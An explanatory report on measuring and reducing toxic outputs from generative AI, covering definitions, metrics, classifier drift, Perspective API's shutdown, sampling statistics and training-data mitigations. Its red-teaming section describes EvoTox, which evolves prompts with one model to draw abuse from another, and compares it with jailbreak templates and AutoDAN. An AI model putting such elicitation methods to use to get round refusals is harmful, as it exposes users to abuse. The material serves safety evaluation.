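# Reducing toxic outputs from generative AI, and how testing and mitigation relate to the decision to deploy

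## What toxic outputs are, where they come from and who can reduce them

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio and other content in response to a request. A toxic output is any such content that is abusive, hateful, threatening, harassing or sexually degrading. The problem is older than today's chatbots. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) reports that Microsoft took down its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016 and apologized publicly after Tay posted hate speech and denied the Holocaust.

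Organisations that build or sell these systems try to lower the toxicity rate, which is the share of outputs to a specified set of prompts that a specified judge labels toxic. They can change the model, steer what it generates, filter its inputs and outputs, or limit who may use it. These measures are called mitigations. Each has drawbacks, and someone eventually has to decide whether the resulting system is fit to release.

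### What counts as toxic

The concept of toxicity comes from the moderation of social media and news comments (*Characteristics of Harmful Text*, 2022), and researchers later applied it to language models. The best-known definition comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's Jigsaw unit will run only until December 31, 2026 (Perspective API, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues adopted this wording for machine-written text in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), but warned that judgements vary with the rater's cultural background and the context the rater infers.

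This definition has problems even for online comments. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, points out that Jigsaw's published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, while its instructions to annotators accepted either one. The review also cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on the site, so toxic content seems to keep some readers there as well as driving others away. Asking whether someone is likely to leave suits chatbots even less, because the user is the only other party to the conversation and may have asked for the abuse. Defining toxicity by content avoids that problem. Toxicity defined this way is also broader than hate speech, which targets people for protected characteristics such as race or religion.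 For example, a chatbot reply that calls the user an idiot is toxic but isn't hate speech.

Even when toxicity is defined by content, whether an output is toxic depends on context. A sentence containing an ethnic slur is historical evidence in a lesson that quotes a 1930s newspaper, but it is abuse in a shop chatbot's reply to a customer. "You are a coward, and everyone in this town knows it" is acceptable as a villain's line in a fiction-writing tool, but it would be an insult if a bank's assistant wrote it to an account holder. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* gives the example of a factual statement about sex, which may be educational in one setting and profane in another.

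*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) takes this dependence furthest. Most detectors, according to the paper, compute y = f(x), where x is a piece of text and y is a label or score. The paper proposes judging an event (x, C, a) instead, where x is the text, C is the context and a is the audience. Toxicity then depends on how strongly the audience perceives a breach of its norms and how much stress that perception causes, each expressed as a number between 0 and 1. An obscene message in Chinese would therefore score low if it were sent to someone who reads no Chinese.

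That is an odd result for a moderation policy. The approach is also hard to apply in testing before release, because nobody has yet read the output and felt any stress. Beforehand, an organisation can write down the audience and norms it assumes and judge outputs against those. Berezin and colleagues want the norms declared in any case.

Another question is whose norms to assume. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) objects that the usual training on pooled preferences applies one standard to all users, although they differ over which language is harmful, acceptable or necessary. It favours adjusting the model's sensitivity during generation. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* had already warned that fitting the standard to a user's social identity invites stereotyping and privacy problems. Letting users choose their own setting would avoid guessing at anyone's identity, but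 it would not protect a third person whom the output abuses.

The distinction between discussing something hateful and promoting it carries over fairly well from product to product, but it is hard to apply. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used it in *Towards Safer Pretraining* to classify web pages as "topical" or "toxic". Their detector, a set of instructions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, found 87 per cent of the toxic pages in the sexual category but only 61 per cent in hate and violence. They attributed the lower figure to pages that merely report hateful statements. Welbl and colleagues' human raters had similar trouble, often finding sarcasm, news-style accounts of violence and quoted abuse ambiguous.

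### Harms that need no offensive words

A system can harm people with polite language. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays certain groups less favourably than others, degrades them, or treats them as if they did not exist. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from earlier work. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) separates what an output does (stereotype, demean or erase) from its effect, which is to entrench a harmful social hierarchy. One of its examples of demeaning speech praises a whole group as "so brave in the face of so much adversity", which is worded as a compliment but reduces the group's members to a single trait. Its examples of erasure include asking whether two groups are "basically the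 same". Neither example contains much that a toxicity classifier, a model that scores content for toxicity, could detect.

The two categories overlap, since a slur aimed at a group is both toxic and demeaning. But erasure needs a different kind of evidence. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines it by comparison. An output erases something if it plays it down relative to an alternative that would do less to reproduce an unjust pattern, given what the output was supposed to reflect. A news summary does not erase someone's nationality if the article never mentioned it. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for giving a group the symbols of another, usually dominant, group. An image generator might do this by dressing one people in another's wedding clothes. Some representational harms are visible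 only across many outputs, such as when a model writes a thousand fantasy stories and every villain is a man.

Reducing toxicity can make representational harm worse. Some systems use blocklists, or lists of forbidden words, to prevent abuse, but these can also prevent talk about race, according to earlier research cited by Liu and colleagues. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* describes a hypothetical assistant that returns nothing when a user types "the Holocaust was" but answers normally about the Cultural Revolution. An organisation that counted only toxic outputs would record both cases as successes.

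False information and dangerous information are also separate problems from toxicity. A courteous answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine is not toxic, and neither are clear, civil instructions for a crime, so a low toxicity rate is not evidence that a model avoids either problem. Some published figures combine these categories. For example, the pages that Mendu and colleagues count as "toxic" include health disinformation, guides to fraud and the promotion of self-harm.

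### How a model comes to produce toxic content

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from training, during which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Many image generators instead start from random noise and remove it in steps, but their training examples also shape the result. After this initial training, developers usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or preferences, partly to discourage abuse.

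The basic procedure for generating text does not check whether the output is toxic. Because the procedure is partly random, the same prompt can produce nine harmless replies and an abusive tenth, so one harmless reply is weak evidence that the next will be harmless too.

The first source of toxicity is the training data. Mendu and colleagues classed 2.1 to 4.1 per cent of pages in the web collections they analysed as toxic, using a broad definition, and found that another 3.4 to 10.6 per cent discussed harmful subjects without promoting them. In a collection of trillions of tokens, a few per cent is a great deal of text. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) note in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* that models with only this initial training can produce abuse even when the prompt is harmless or ambiguous. Later training can also undo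 work done to make a model safer. Their survey describes one experiment in which fine-tuning on a small toxic dataset in a single language broke a model's safety behaviour in other languages, and another in which teaching a model a new language from harmless text weakened its refusals.

Users are the second source. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) examined chatbot conversations that a classifier had flagged and found that the user had demanded toxic content in all of them, sometimes with a follow-up as mild as "Tell me more". Sometimes a milder reply would still have met the request. The evidence from larger collections is less clear. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that people had shared publicly from five chatbot services. Within each service, conversations with more toxic users also tended to have more toxic replies, with correlations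 between 0.45 and 0.66. The correlations do not show whether the user or the chatbot was toxic first, and chats that people choose to publish are not a representative sample of all chats.

Evidence also suggests that users do not account for all toxic outputs. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of ChatGPT logs, shows that a higher share of the chatbot's turns than of its users' turns were toxic in April and May 2023, before the chatbot's share began to fall steadily. Whether users or chatbots appear more toxic also depends on the classifier. In ShareChat, Detoxify flagged 4.1 per cent of user turns and 1.6 per cent of chatbot turns, while OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9 and 3.2 per cent.

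The third source is the organisation that runs the product. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Dan and colleagues cite research in which giving a model a persona through the system prompt made it more toxic. Many products also insert retrieved documents, search results or posts into the model's input, and the model can repeat any abuse they contain. xAI's Grok, for example, can draw on live posts from X. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.3 per cent of Grok's replies in ShareChat, the highest share of the five services, but the figures don't separate the effect of the posts from that of Grok's users or its training.

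### Who controls what

The developer is the organisation that trains a model, and the deployer is the one that offers it to users in a product. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website is normally only a deployer, and its options for reducing toxic outputs depend on whether the model is closed or open. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access, while the developer of an open model publishes the weights for anyone to download.

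| Control | Developer | Deployer renting a closed model | Deployer running an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data and fine-tuning | Yes | No | No |
| Further fine-tuning | Yes | Only if the developer offers it | Yes |
| Token probabilities and internal workings | Yes | A few settings at most | Yes |
| System prompt and retrieved material | In its own products | Yes | Yes |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | On the service it hosts | Yes, on top of the developer's | Yes, but it must supply them |
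| Release and withdrawal | Of the model; it cannot recall downloaded copies | Of the product | Of the product |

The renter has fewer controls and less certainty. An update by the developer can change the toxicity rate of the bank's chatbot even if the bank changes nothing, and the bank's earlier test results then apply only to the old version. A deployer with an open model can keep its version fixed, but it takes on work the developer would otherwise have done. If it fine-tunes the model, it also risks weakening the model's refusals, as Dan and colleagues describe.

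The developer knows most about the training data, but it often cannot tell whether a given slur will appear in a history lesson or in a reply to a customer. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* similarly points out, in discussing fairness, that it is hard to identify the people a model may affect before anyone has chosen a product or an audience. A developer's published toxicity rate is therefore a poor substitute for a test in the deployer's own product.

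### The order of the work

Ideally, the organisation measures toxicity in the product it intends to offer, applies mitigations, and measures again to find the residual rate, which is the toxicity that remains with every mitigation switched on. It then decides whether to deploy, and monitors the system once people are using it. The second measurement is easy to skip, but it matters because a mitigation may fail, or may work by blocking legitimate speech, as the blocklists did.

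Some organisations work in a different order. Harvey and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluate language-model systems for representational harms. Several said they put off measuring a harm when they did not yet know how to mitigate it, so what they looked for depended on what they thought they could fix. The interviews show that this happens, but the sample was too small, and the response rate too low, to show how common it is.

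Limited authority is another obstacle. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in such roles. The managers described their job as upholding standards set by senior leaders, although co-workers tend to assume that product managers decide what ships. The study also found that audits, adversarial testing and delayed launches need incentives from the organisation. If leaders have committed to a launch before anyone has measured toxicity, testers can still influence which mitigations go into the product, but not whether it is released.

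## How toxicity is tested and what a result can support

To test a system for toxicity, a tester chooses a set of prompts, has the system answer each one several times, scores every answer, and reduces the scores to one or two summary numbers. Choices at each step can change those numbers by a large factor, so a published toxicity rate means little to a reader who doesn't know which prompts were used and who or what scored the answers.

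### From prompts to a summary number

Much of today's toxicity testing goes back to the dataset *RealToxicityPrompts*. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and used Perspective API to score their toxicity from 0 to 1. They kept 25,000 sentences from each quarter of that scale, so the dataset has far more toxic text than an ordinary sample of the web. They split each sentence in two and used the first half as a prompt. Five language models of the time, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, continued each prompt 25 times, for up to 20 tokens, and Perspective API scored the continuations.

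The paper introduced two metrics that researchers still use. Call the number of prompts N, the number of outputs per prompt k, and the highest score among the k outputs for prompt i Mᵢ. Then:

- expected maximum toxicity = (M₁ + M₂ + … + M_N) / N, which is the average over prompts of the worst score;
- toxicity probability = (number of prompts with Mᵢ ≥ 0.5) / N, which is the share of prompts with at least one output at or over the threshold.

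Suppose a tester draws three outputs for each of two prompts. The first prompt's outputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the second's score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Expected maximum toxicity is (0.7 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.5, and toxicity probability is one half, although only one output in six crossed the threshold. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, call this one-in-six share the toxic fraction. It is the main toxicity measure in HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models.

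Most people would take "toxicity rate" to mean the toxic fraction, and could easily mistake toxicity probability for it. If each output independently has a 1 per cent chance of being toxic, the chance that 25 outputs are all non-toxic is 0.99²⁵, or about 0.78, which leaves about a 22 per cent chance that at least one is toxic. With five outputs per prompt, as in HELM, that chance would be about 5 per cent. The model is the same in both cases, so toxicity probabilities are comparable only when k, the number of outputs per prompt, is the same.

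Gehman and colleagues' results show how the number of outputs drawn can affect a ranking. They compared several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, drawing 25 outputs per prompt for most of them but only 10 for PPLM, a slow method that adjusts the model's internal state during generation. On non-toxic prompts, PPLM had the lowest toxicity probability (the chance of at least one toxic output among those drawn) at 17 per cent, followed by further training on non-toxic text at 23 per cent. But if every prompt carried the same risk, further training would have scored about 10 per cent with 10 draws.

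In practice, some prompts are riskier than others. If one prompt in 100 always produces abuse and the other 99 never do, the toxic fraction and the toxicity probability are both 1 per cent, however many outputs the tester draws from each prompt. A real model falls somewhere between this case and the 22 per cent case, in which every prompt carries equal risk. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, a 2026 replication, reports that 4.2 per cent of GPT-2's outputs scored over 0.5. Equal risk across prompts would turn this into a toxicity probability of about 66 per cent at k = 25, while Gehman and colleagues measured 48 per cent on non-toxic prompts. The two set-ups differ, so the comparison is loose, but uneven risk would produce a gap in this direction.

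A model's settings also affect test results. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent a model 100 malicious instructions at different temperatures (the setting that controls how random the generation is). The average success rate of a single attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts spread over a much wider range. Two configurations can therefore look equally safe when judged on one attempt but quite different when judged on the worst of 25.

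### How much depends on the prompts

Even in 2020, a model's toxicity score depended heavily on the prompts used to test it. When GPT-2 generated 25 continuations of each prompt, at least one was toxic for 88 per cent of toxic prompts and 48 per cent of non-toxic ones. Some prompts that led every model to produce toxic text were themselves harmless, and ended with an opening quotation mark or partway through a stock phrase.

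In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) ran a similar test on seven open models, using prompts from DecodingTrust, a collection of trustworthiness tests. For two of the models, they could compare the base version, which has had only its initial training, with an instruction-tuned version, which the developer has trained further to follow requests.

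| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | "Toxicity probability", non-toxic prompts | "Toxicity probability", toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.35 | 0.84 | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.22 | 0.56 | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.35 | 0.86 | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.19 | 0.66 | 4.7% | 79.3% |

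The instruction-tuned versions did much better on ordinary prompts but still failed on most of the toxic ones. The exact meaning of the percentages is less clear. Zhang and colleagues describe their toxicity probability as an average toxicity score, but an average can't be 0.988 when the maximum is 0.84. The figures look more like a share of prompts or outputs over a threshold. The paper also doesn't give the number of outputs per prompt, so nobody can compare the results with those from 2020. The comparison between base and tuned versions is still valid, as long as both went through the same procedure.

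ToxiGen is a dataset of subtler hate speech, most of which contains none of the words that trigger simple filters. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) used ToxiGen prompts as a stress test and found toxic responses 39.5 per cent of the time from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and 34 to 38 per cent from three other instruction-tuned models. Across three sets of prompts, the published figures for this Llama model are therefore about 3, 40 and 63 per cent. None of these figures is wrong, but they don't estimate how often a user of a particular product would encounter abuse.

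Companies see the same effect in their own tests. OpenAI reports the share of responses that its graders did not find unsafe. On its standard test set, its ChatGPT agent scored 1.000 for hate, a category that includes threatening harassment, according to an OpenAI footnote. On a harder set, the same system scored 0.803 for threatening harassment alone. A deployer who saw only the standard results could have missed this problem.

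OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with a model released in September, reports that the company built the harder set from difficult conversations in real use, focusing on cases that existing models handled badly. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a set is good for measuring progress, but it is biased in favor of new models. Generation is partly random, so some of the old models' failures were bad luck, and a new model would handle some of those cases better even if it were no safer overall. OpenAI acknowledges a related effect in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Older models do worse on these tests partly because attackers designed the prompts to beat them.

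Tests with hard prompts also don't show how low the rate of toxic outputs has to be. *GLaM* (2021), which describes one of Google's early large models, suggests that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be very problematic for an application. Rates that low are difficult to measure, partly because of scoring errors.

### Scoring by people, classifiers and language models

Toxicity depends on how readers take a text, so human judgment is the natural reference for measuring it. But scoring by hand is slow and expensive, and Pozzobon and colleagues warn of lasting psychological harm to people who read abuse as a job. Most large tests therefore use a classifier, which testers check against human ratings on a small sample. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 human-written documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs themselves, and agreed with Perspective API on 88 per cent of the documents and 80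 per cent of the outputs. Agreement may have been lower on the outputs because Jigsaw had trained Perspective API on comments written by people.

A classifier's score is also easy to misread. Gehman and colleagues treated a Perspective score as the probability that a text was toxic, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Even if a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity on that dataset, the chance is much lower where toxicity is rare. If one output in 100 is toxic, the same score would correspond to odds of 9 × (1/99), or about one chance in twelve. This is a reason to have people check high-scoring outputs before anyone reports a toxicity rate.

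A judge's errors matter most when the true rate of toxicity is low. For example, a system might produce toxic outputs 0.5 per cent of the time, and the judge might catch 80 per cent of them (its recall) but also flag 1 per cent of harmless outputs (its false positive rate). The measured rate is then 0.005 × 0.8 + 0.995 × 0.01, or 1.4 per cent, which is almost three times the true rate, and about seven in ten flagged outputs are harmless. If a mitigation halved the real toxicity, the measured rate would fall only to 1.2 per cent, and the tester might well conclude that the mitigation had barely worked.

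Some errors also affect particular groups. Hartmann and colleagues collect evidence that Perspective API over-flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs, while it misses implicit hate. They cite a Hindi insult that scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97. A low toxicity rate from a multilingual product might only mean that the classifier works poorly in languages other than English.

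The newer option is to use a language model as the judge. In its GPT-5 tests, OpenAI used such graders on multi-turn conversations to check each response against the company's own policies. *TriEval* (2026), a test pipeline for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, replaces Perspective API with a language-model judge because the API can change between versions. A language model can take in the earlier conversation and a written policy, so it is better suited to judging toxicity in context than a classifier that sees one isolated text. However, the judge's instructions now contain the definition of toxicity, and a small edit to them can change the measured toxicity rate. A hosted judge that its developer updates can also change between versions, just as Perspective API can. Hartmann and colleagues ask anyone who uses a model as judge to publish its parameters and system prompt.

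### The end of Perspective API

Many researchers rely on Perspective API, a toxicity classifier that none of them controls, and its errors can affect both their models and their tests. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data. Some research used it both to filter the training data and to score the resulting model. If the classifier wrongly treats a dialect as toxic, the filter removes text in that dialect, the model never learns it, and the final test cannot reveal the loss because the scores contain the same error.

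Jigsaw also retrained the model behind the service without giving users version numbers, and announced only some of the changes. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect in February 2023 by rescoring the same text in RealToxicityPrompts. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, and the number of full sentences scoring 0.75 or more fell from 25,000 to about 5,000.

Benchmarks and papers usually compared new models' scores with old models' original scores, even though the scoring tool had changed in between. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs of the 37 models in HELM, the toxic fraction changed for 13 of them, and the ranking changed in 24 places. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, rose from 35th place to 23rd. A new mitigation can also seem to beat an old one just because the scoring tool has become more lenient in the meantime. The expected maximum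 toxicity of one technique, UDDIA, dropped from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent within months of its acceptance at a conference, and after rescoring it looked worse relative to rival methods than its paper had reported.

Rescoring only the outputs does not fix this either. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many kept the 2020 labels for the prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this made models look less toxic than when both prompts and outputs were rescored, probably because the old labels left thousands of milder prompts in the toxic group that the new version no longer counted as toxic.

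Jigsaw is closing Perspective API, citing lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with migration. After December 31, nobody can rerun tests that depended on the service, including Zhang and colleagues' study of base and tuned models. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which will let people compare a new classifier with the old one on familiar material, but they recommend the archive only as a historical reference. A company that has tracked its own product with Perspective API would need to score a batch of outputs with both the old and new classifiers before the end of the year. Otherwise, it won't know whether a jump in scores in January came from the product or the change of classifier.

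The available replacements for Perspective API also have weaknesses. Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and it covers seven languages where Perspective API covered 18. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model while keeping the same name, which is how the problems with Perspective API began. Open models that take a written policy as input let each tester define toxicity, but testers who write different policies get different results. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier offers both reliable versioning and a clearly bounded definition. For repeated tests of one product, a fixed copy of an open model seems the better choice, because a known and stable bias distorts a before-and-after comparison less than an unknown change does.

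### Searching for failures

The tests described so far all work through a list of prompts. In red teaming, people or programs instead search for inputs that make a system fail. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated example, EvoTox.

EvoTox uses one language model to attack another. It starts with a question from a public set of potentially harmful ones. The attacking model rewrites the question in five ways, aiming for homophobic, insulting, racist, sexist and generally toxic replies. The target model answers all five, and Perspective API scores the answers for toxicity. If the highest score at least matches the earlier question's score, the rewrite that produced it becomes the starting point for the next round. Otherwise, the tool keeps the earlier question. A search of ten rounds produces 50 tests. Corbo and colleagues repeated every search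 100 times on four models with 7 to 671 billion parameters, and used a fifth, uncensored model only to write prompts.

EvoTox searches reached higher toxicity scores than random questions, two public sets of harmful requests, standard jailbreak templates and an automated jailbreak tool called AutoDAN. In every comparison, a randomly chosen EvoTox run had a more than 90 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen run of the other method. Jailbreak templates occasionally produced a higher peak score, but they did much worse on average. AutoDAN got the fewest refusals from the models it could be run on, but the answers had low toxicity scores. Counting refusals therefore does not measure toxicity, because a model can comply with a harmful request in civil language.

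A search that maximises a classifier's score may find responses that the classifier wrongly scores as toxic. Corbo and colleagues checked for this by asking 30 psychologists and psychotherapists to rate a sample of 60 responses from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Responses to the original questions averaged 1.6 and responses to the evolved ones averaged 4.5, so the search had found real abuse. The raters agreed only moderately and were all Western Europeans, which limits how far the ratings apply to other audiences. In a separate survey, 81 people found the evolved prompts more fluent than the jailbreaks and only slightly less fluent than the original questions, so an ordinary user could plausibly type something like them.

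EvoTox cannot show how many ordinary users would send such prompts. It selects each evolved prompt from dozens of rewrites based on toxicity, without regard to how common the wording is. The rating of 4.5 describes how bad the replies found by the search were, and it would be the same whether one user in 20 sent such prompts or nobody did. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) make the general point in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, a paper about how companies such as their employer, Microsoft, test AI products. A verified failure proves that the failure is possible, but to say how often it happens, a tester also needs a defined population of users, a fair way of sampling from it, and an idea of how often users get into the situation.

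Success rates from red teaming are easy to mistake for general frequencies. If an attack works 65 times in 100, the 65 per cent describes only that attack, those prompts, that judge and that number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues compare careless use of such numbers to a medical trial that sets the two-year survival of one group of patients against the three-year survival of another. The number of attempts alone can decide the outcome. In one test in the GPT-6 Astra card, attackers adapt to the model's replies over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every one of n attempts. OpenAI plots the result against n, which is more honest than reporting a single percentage.

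When red teaming finds no toxic outputs, it shows only that the attackers who tried failed with the budget they had. A better or more patient attacker might succeed.

### When a test finds no toxic outputs

A random sample of ordinary prompts can support a claim about how often outputs are toxic, though a weaker one than people tend to expect. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from a product's real use, takes one output for each, and finds no toxic ones. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is at least 5 per cent for any rate up to about 0.3 per cent, so 0.3 per cent is the approximate upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. In general, if none of n outputs is toxic, the upper limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

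For a product that gives 2 million responses a day, 0.3 per cent is 6,000 toxic outputs a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot rule out 6,000. To lower the limit to 20 a day, the tester would need about 300,000 clean outputs. One toxic output among the 1,000 tested would raise the upper limit to about 0.47 per cent.

This guarantee depends on conditions that test sets seldom meet. The first is that the outputs are independent. Suppose the tester takes 25 outputs for each of 40 prompts, which still gives 1,000 in total. In the worst case, where each prompt either always or never produces abuse, the test has only 40 independent results, and the upper limit is around 7 per cent. Using 1,000 different prompts with one output each is a much better way to estimate a rate.

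The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every toxic output. If it catches only 60 per cent of them, the limit rises from 0.3 to 0.5 per cent, or 10,000 outputs a day. The test result would not show the difference, because the judge flags no outputs in either case.

Finally, the prompts have to represent what users will send. Before launch there are no users to sample from, so testers use public datasets, traffic from an older product, or model-written prompts. OpenAI tested its voice products with synthetic prompts converted to speech, which let it cover rare situations deliberately, but it cautions that the scores do not indicate performance across all traffic. After launch, as Palia and colleagues note, privacy rules may stop the company from keeping or reading the conversations it would need. Use also changes over time. A sample from the first month would poorly represent a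 later week in which thousands of teenagers try to provoke the chatbot as part of a social media game.

The rule of three is most useful as a check on overconfidence. A deployer who reports no toxic outputs in 1,000 prompts from a convenient test set can't conclude even that the true rate of toxic outputs is at most 0.3 per cent.

### From a model to a product, and from a result to a decision

The model that a developer tests also differs from the product that people use. OpenAI ran the hard conversations in the GPT-6 Astra card without system-level safeguards, to see how the model behaves by itself. A product built on the model may be safer than these scores indicate, because filters can catch some of the model's failures. It may also be less safe, if a deployer gives the model an abrasive persona or feeds it abusive posts.

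Palia and colleagues call this problem the "illusion of evaluation" in their title, meaning the appearance of safety that arises when people treat a test result as proof of something the test did not measure. In their account, a product may inherit a model's tendency to produce harmful content, but it does not inherit the measured rate or the conclusion that the rate was acceptable. Anyone who wants to apply a test result to a product has to list what has changed from the tested system and explain why the result still holds. For toxicity, the list would include changes to the system prompt, filters, retrieved material, languages and users. If the explanation fails for one of these changes, the deployer can test that part again or make a narrower claim.

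They also argue that the evidence a company needs depends on what it is deciding. If a tester finds that a bank's assistant has answered a customer with a racial slur, that one conversation is enough reason to fix the fault, without an estimate of how often it happens. Choosing between two models requires a matched comparison, with the same prompts, settings and judge for both. Even if a flawed test set makes both rates too high, the choice can still be sound if the flaw affects both models alike. OpenAI made this kind of comparison in August 2026, when it checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol differed significantly from the previous production model in each category of disallowed content.

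A decision to launch requires more than a toxicity test result. Palia and colleagues mention tests of the product itself, assumptions about how many people will be exposed to the risk, working controls, monitoring, and the capacity to respond when something goes wrong. A comparison showing that model A beats model B may settle which to use without giving a reason to deploy either. Palia and colleagues reject a universal passing score. They leave each company to set its own rule, usually as release criteria, and to name the person who accepts the remaining uncertainty.

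To keep these questions apart, they propose a written record that ties one version of a product and one precise claim to one decision. The reviewer states what the evidence supports and what it leaves open, and may enter "insufficient evidence" as the result. For the bank, the claim might be that, in English and with the current system prompt and filters, fewer than one reply in 10,000 to ordinary customer questions is toxic. Stating the claim this precisely makes it clear that neither a developer's score on hard prompts nor a test of 1,000 questions with no toxic replies establishes it.

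The argument rests on the authors' experience and on twelve illustrative products. The authors have no data yet on whether such records change anyone's decisions, and they admit that the form could become "compliance theater" if companies reward people for filling it in. The form may also be more than a small deployer can manage, although its core, writing down the claim before looking at the score, takes almost no effort.

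Much of the paper concerns agents, which are systems that act through tools, and some of the difficulties it describes are milder for toxicity. A tester who wants to know whether an agent issued a refund has to check the bank's ledger, because the agent's own statement doesn't prove that it did. A toxic reply is itself the harm, so the tester only needs to check whether it got past the filters and reached the user. If an agent can send email or post in public, the tester also needs to check what it sent and to whom.

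## Changing the model through its training data and fine-tuning

Developers can reduce a model's toxicity by changing the text it learns from, fine-tuning it on better answers, or editing the weights of the finished model. All of these change the probabilities the model assigns to words, so the benefit carries over to the products built on it and requires no extra computation per reply. However, the next round of training often removes this benefit.

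### Removing, rewriting or labelling training data

Removing toxic documents from the training data is the simplest method, and developers still use it. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content out of a model's initial training data and then adding separate safety training.

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) measured how much filtering the training data reduces toxicity by itself. They trained small open models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text. They sampled 25 outputs per prompt, and without filtering, the one-billion-parameter Pythia model produced at least one toxic output for 59 per cent of prompts. Removing documents that contained banned words lowered this share to 45 per cent, and removing those that the Detoxify classifier scored above 0.25 lowered it to 36 per cent. The model's ability to predict ordinary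 text hardly changed. The test was hard because half the prompts were themselves toxic, but the model still produced a lot of toxic text after fairly strict filtering.

These numbers don't measure the harm done when a classifier misjudges dialects and reclaimed slurs. Dan and colleagues cite research arguing that filtering can make vulnerable groups even more underrepresented.

Rewriting tries to keep a document's content while removing the abuse. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prompts a language model to rewrite a toxic passage without changing its meaning. At each step, the software compares the model's token probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on hate speech, and lowers the scores of the tokens that the smaller model favours most relative to the larger one. When the models disagree more, it lowers the scores of more tokens and lowers them further.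 It produces several rewrites at different temperatures and keeps the one with the highest value of λ(1 − t) + (1 − λ)s, where t is the rewrite's toxicity score, s is its similarity in meaning to the original, and λ sets the balance between them (0.5 in the main experiment).

Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned four older models on the rewritten text. The table compares the fine-tuned models with the originals and with the best of three other methods. Perplexity measures how unlikely the output is according to another language model, so a higher number suggests less fluent text. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

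| Model | Toxicity probability, untreated | Best rival | After fine-tuning on rewritten text | Perplexity, before and after | MMLU score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54% | 42% | 18% | 17.5, 21.5 | 31.8%, 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 59% | 28% | 16% | 7.5, 18.4 | 40.9%, 38.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% | 26% | 16% | 16.7, 22.9 | 34.1%, 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 59% | 29% | 13% | 10.7, 25.0 | 39.3%, 35.1% |

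The reductions are large, but so is the loss of quality. GPT2-XL's outputs also became about half as varied, measured by the share of distinct word pairs. The small drops in MMLU scores are not very reassuring, because the models' scores were already close to what guessing would give and had little room to fall.

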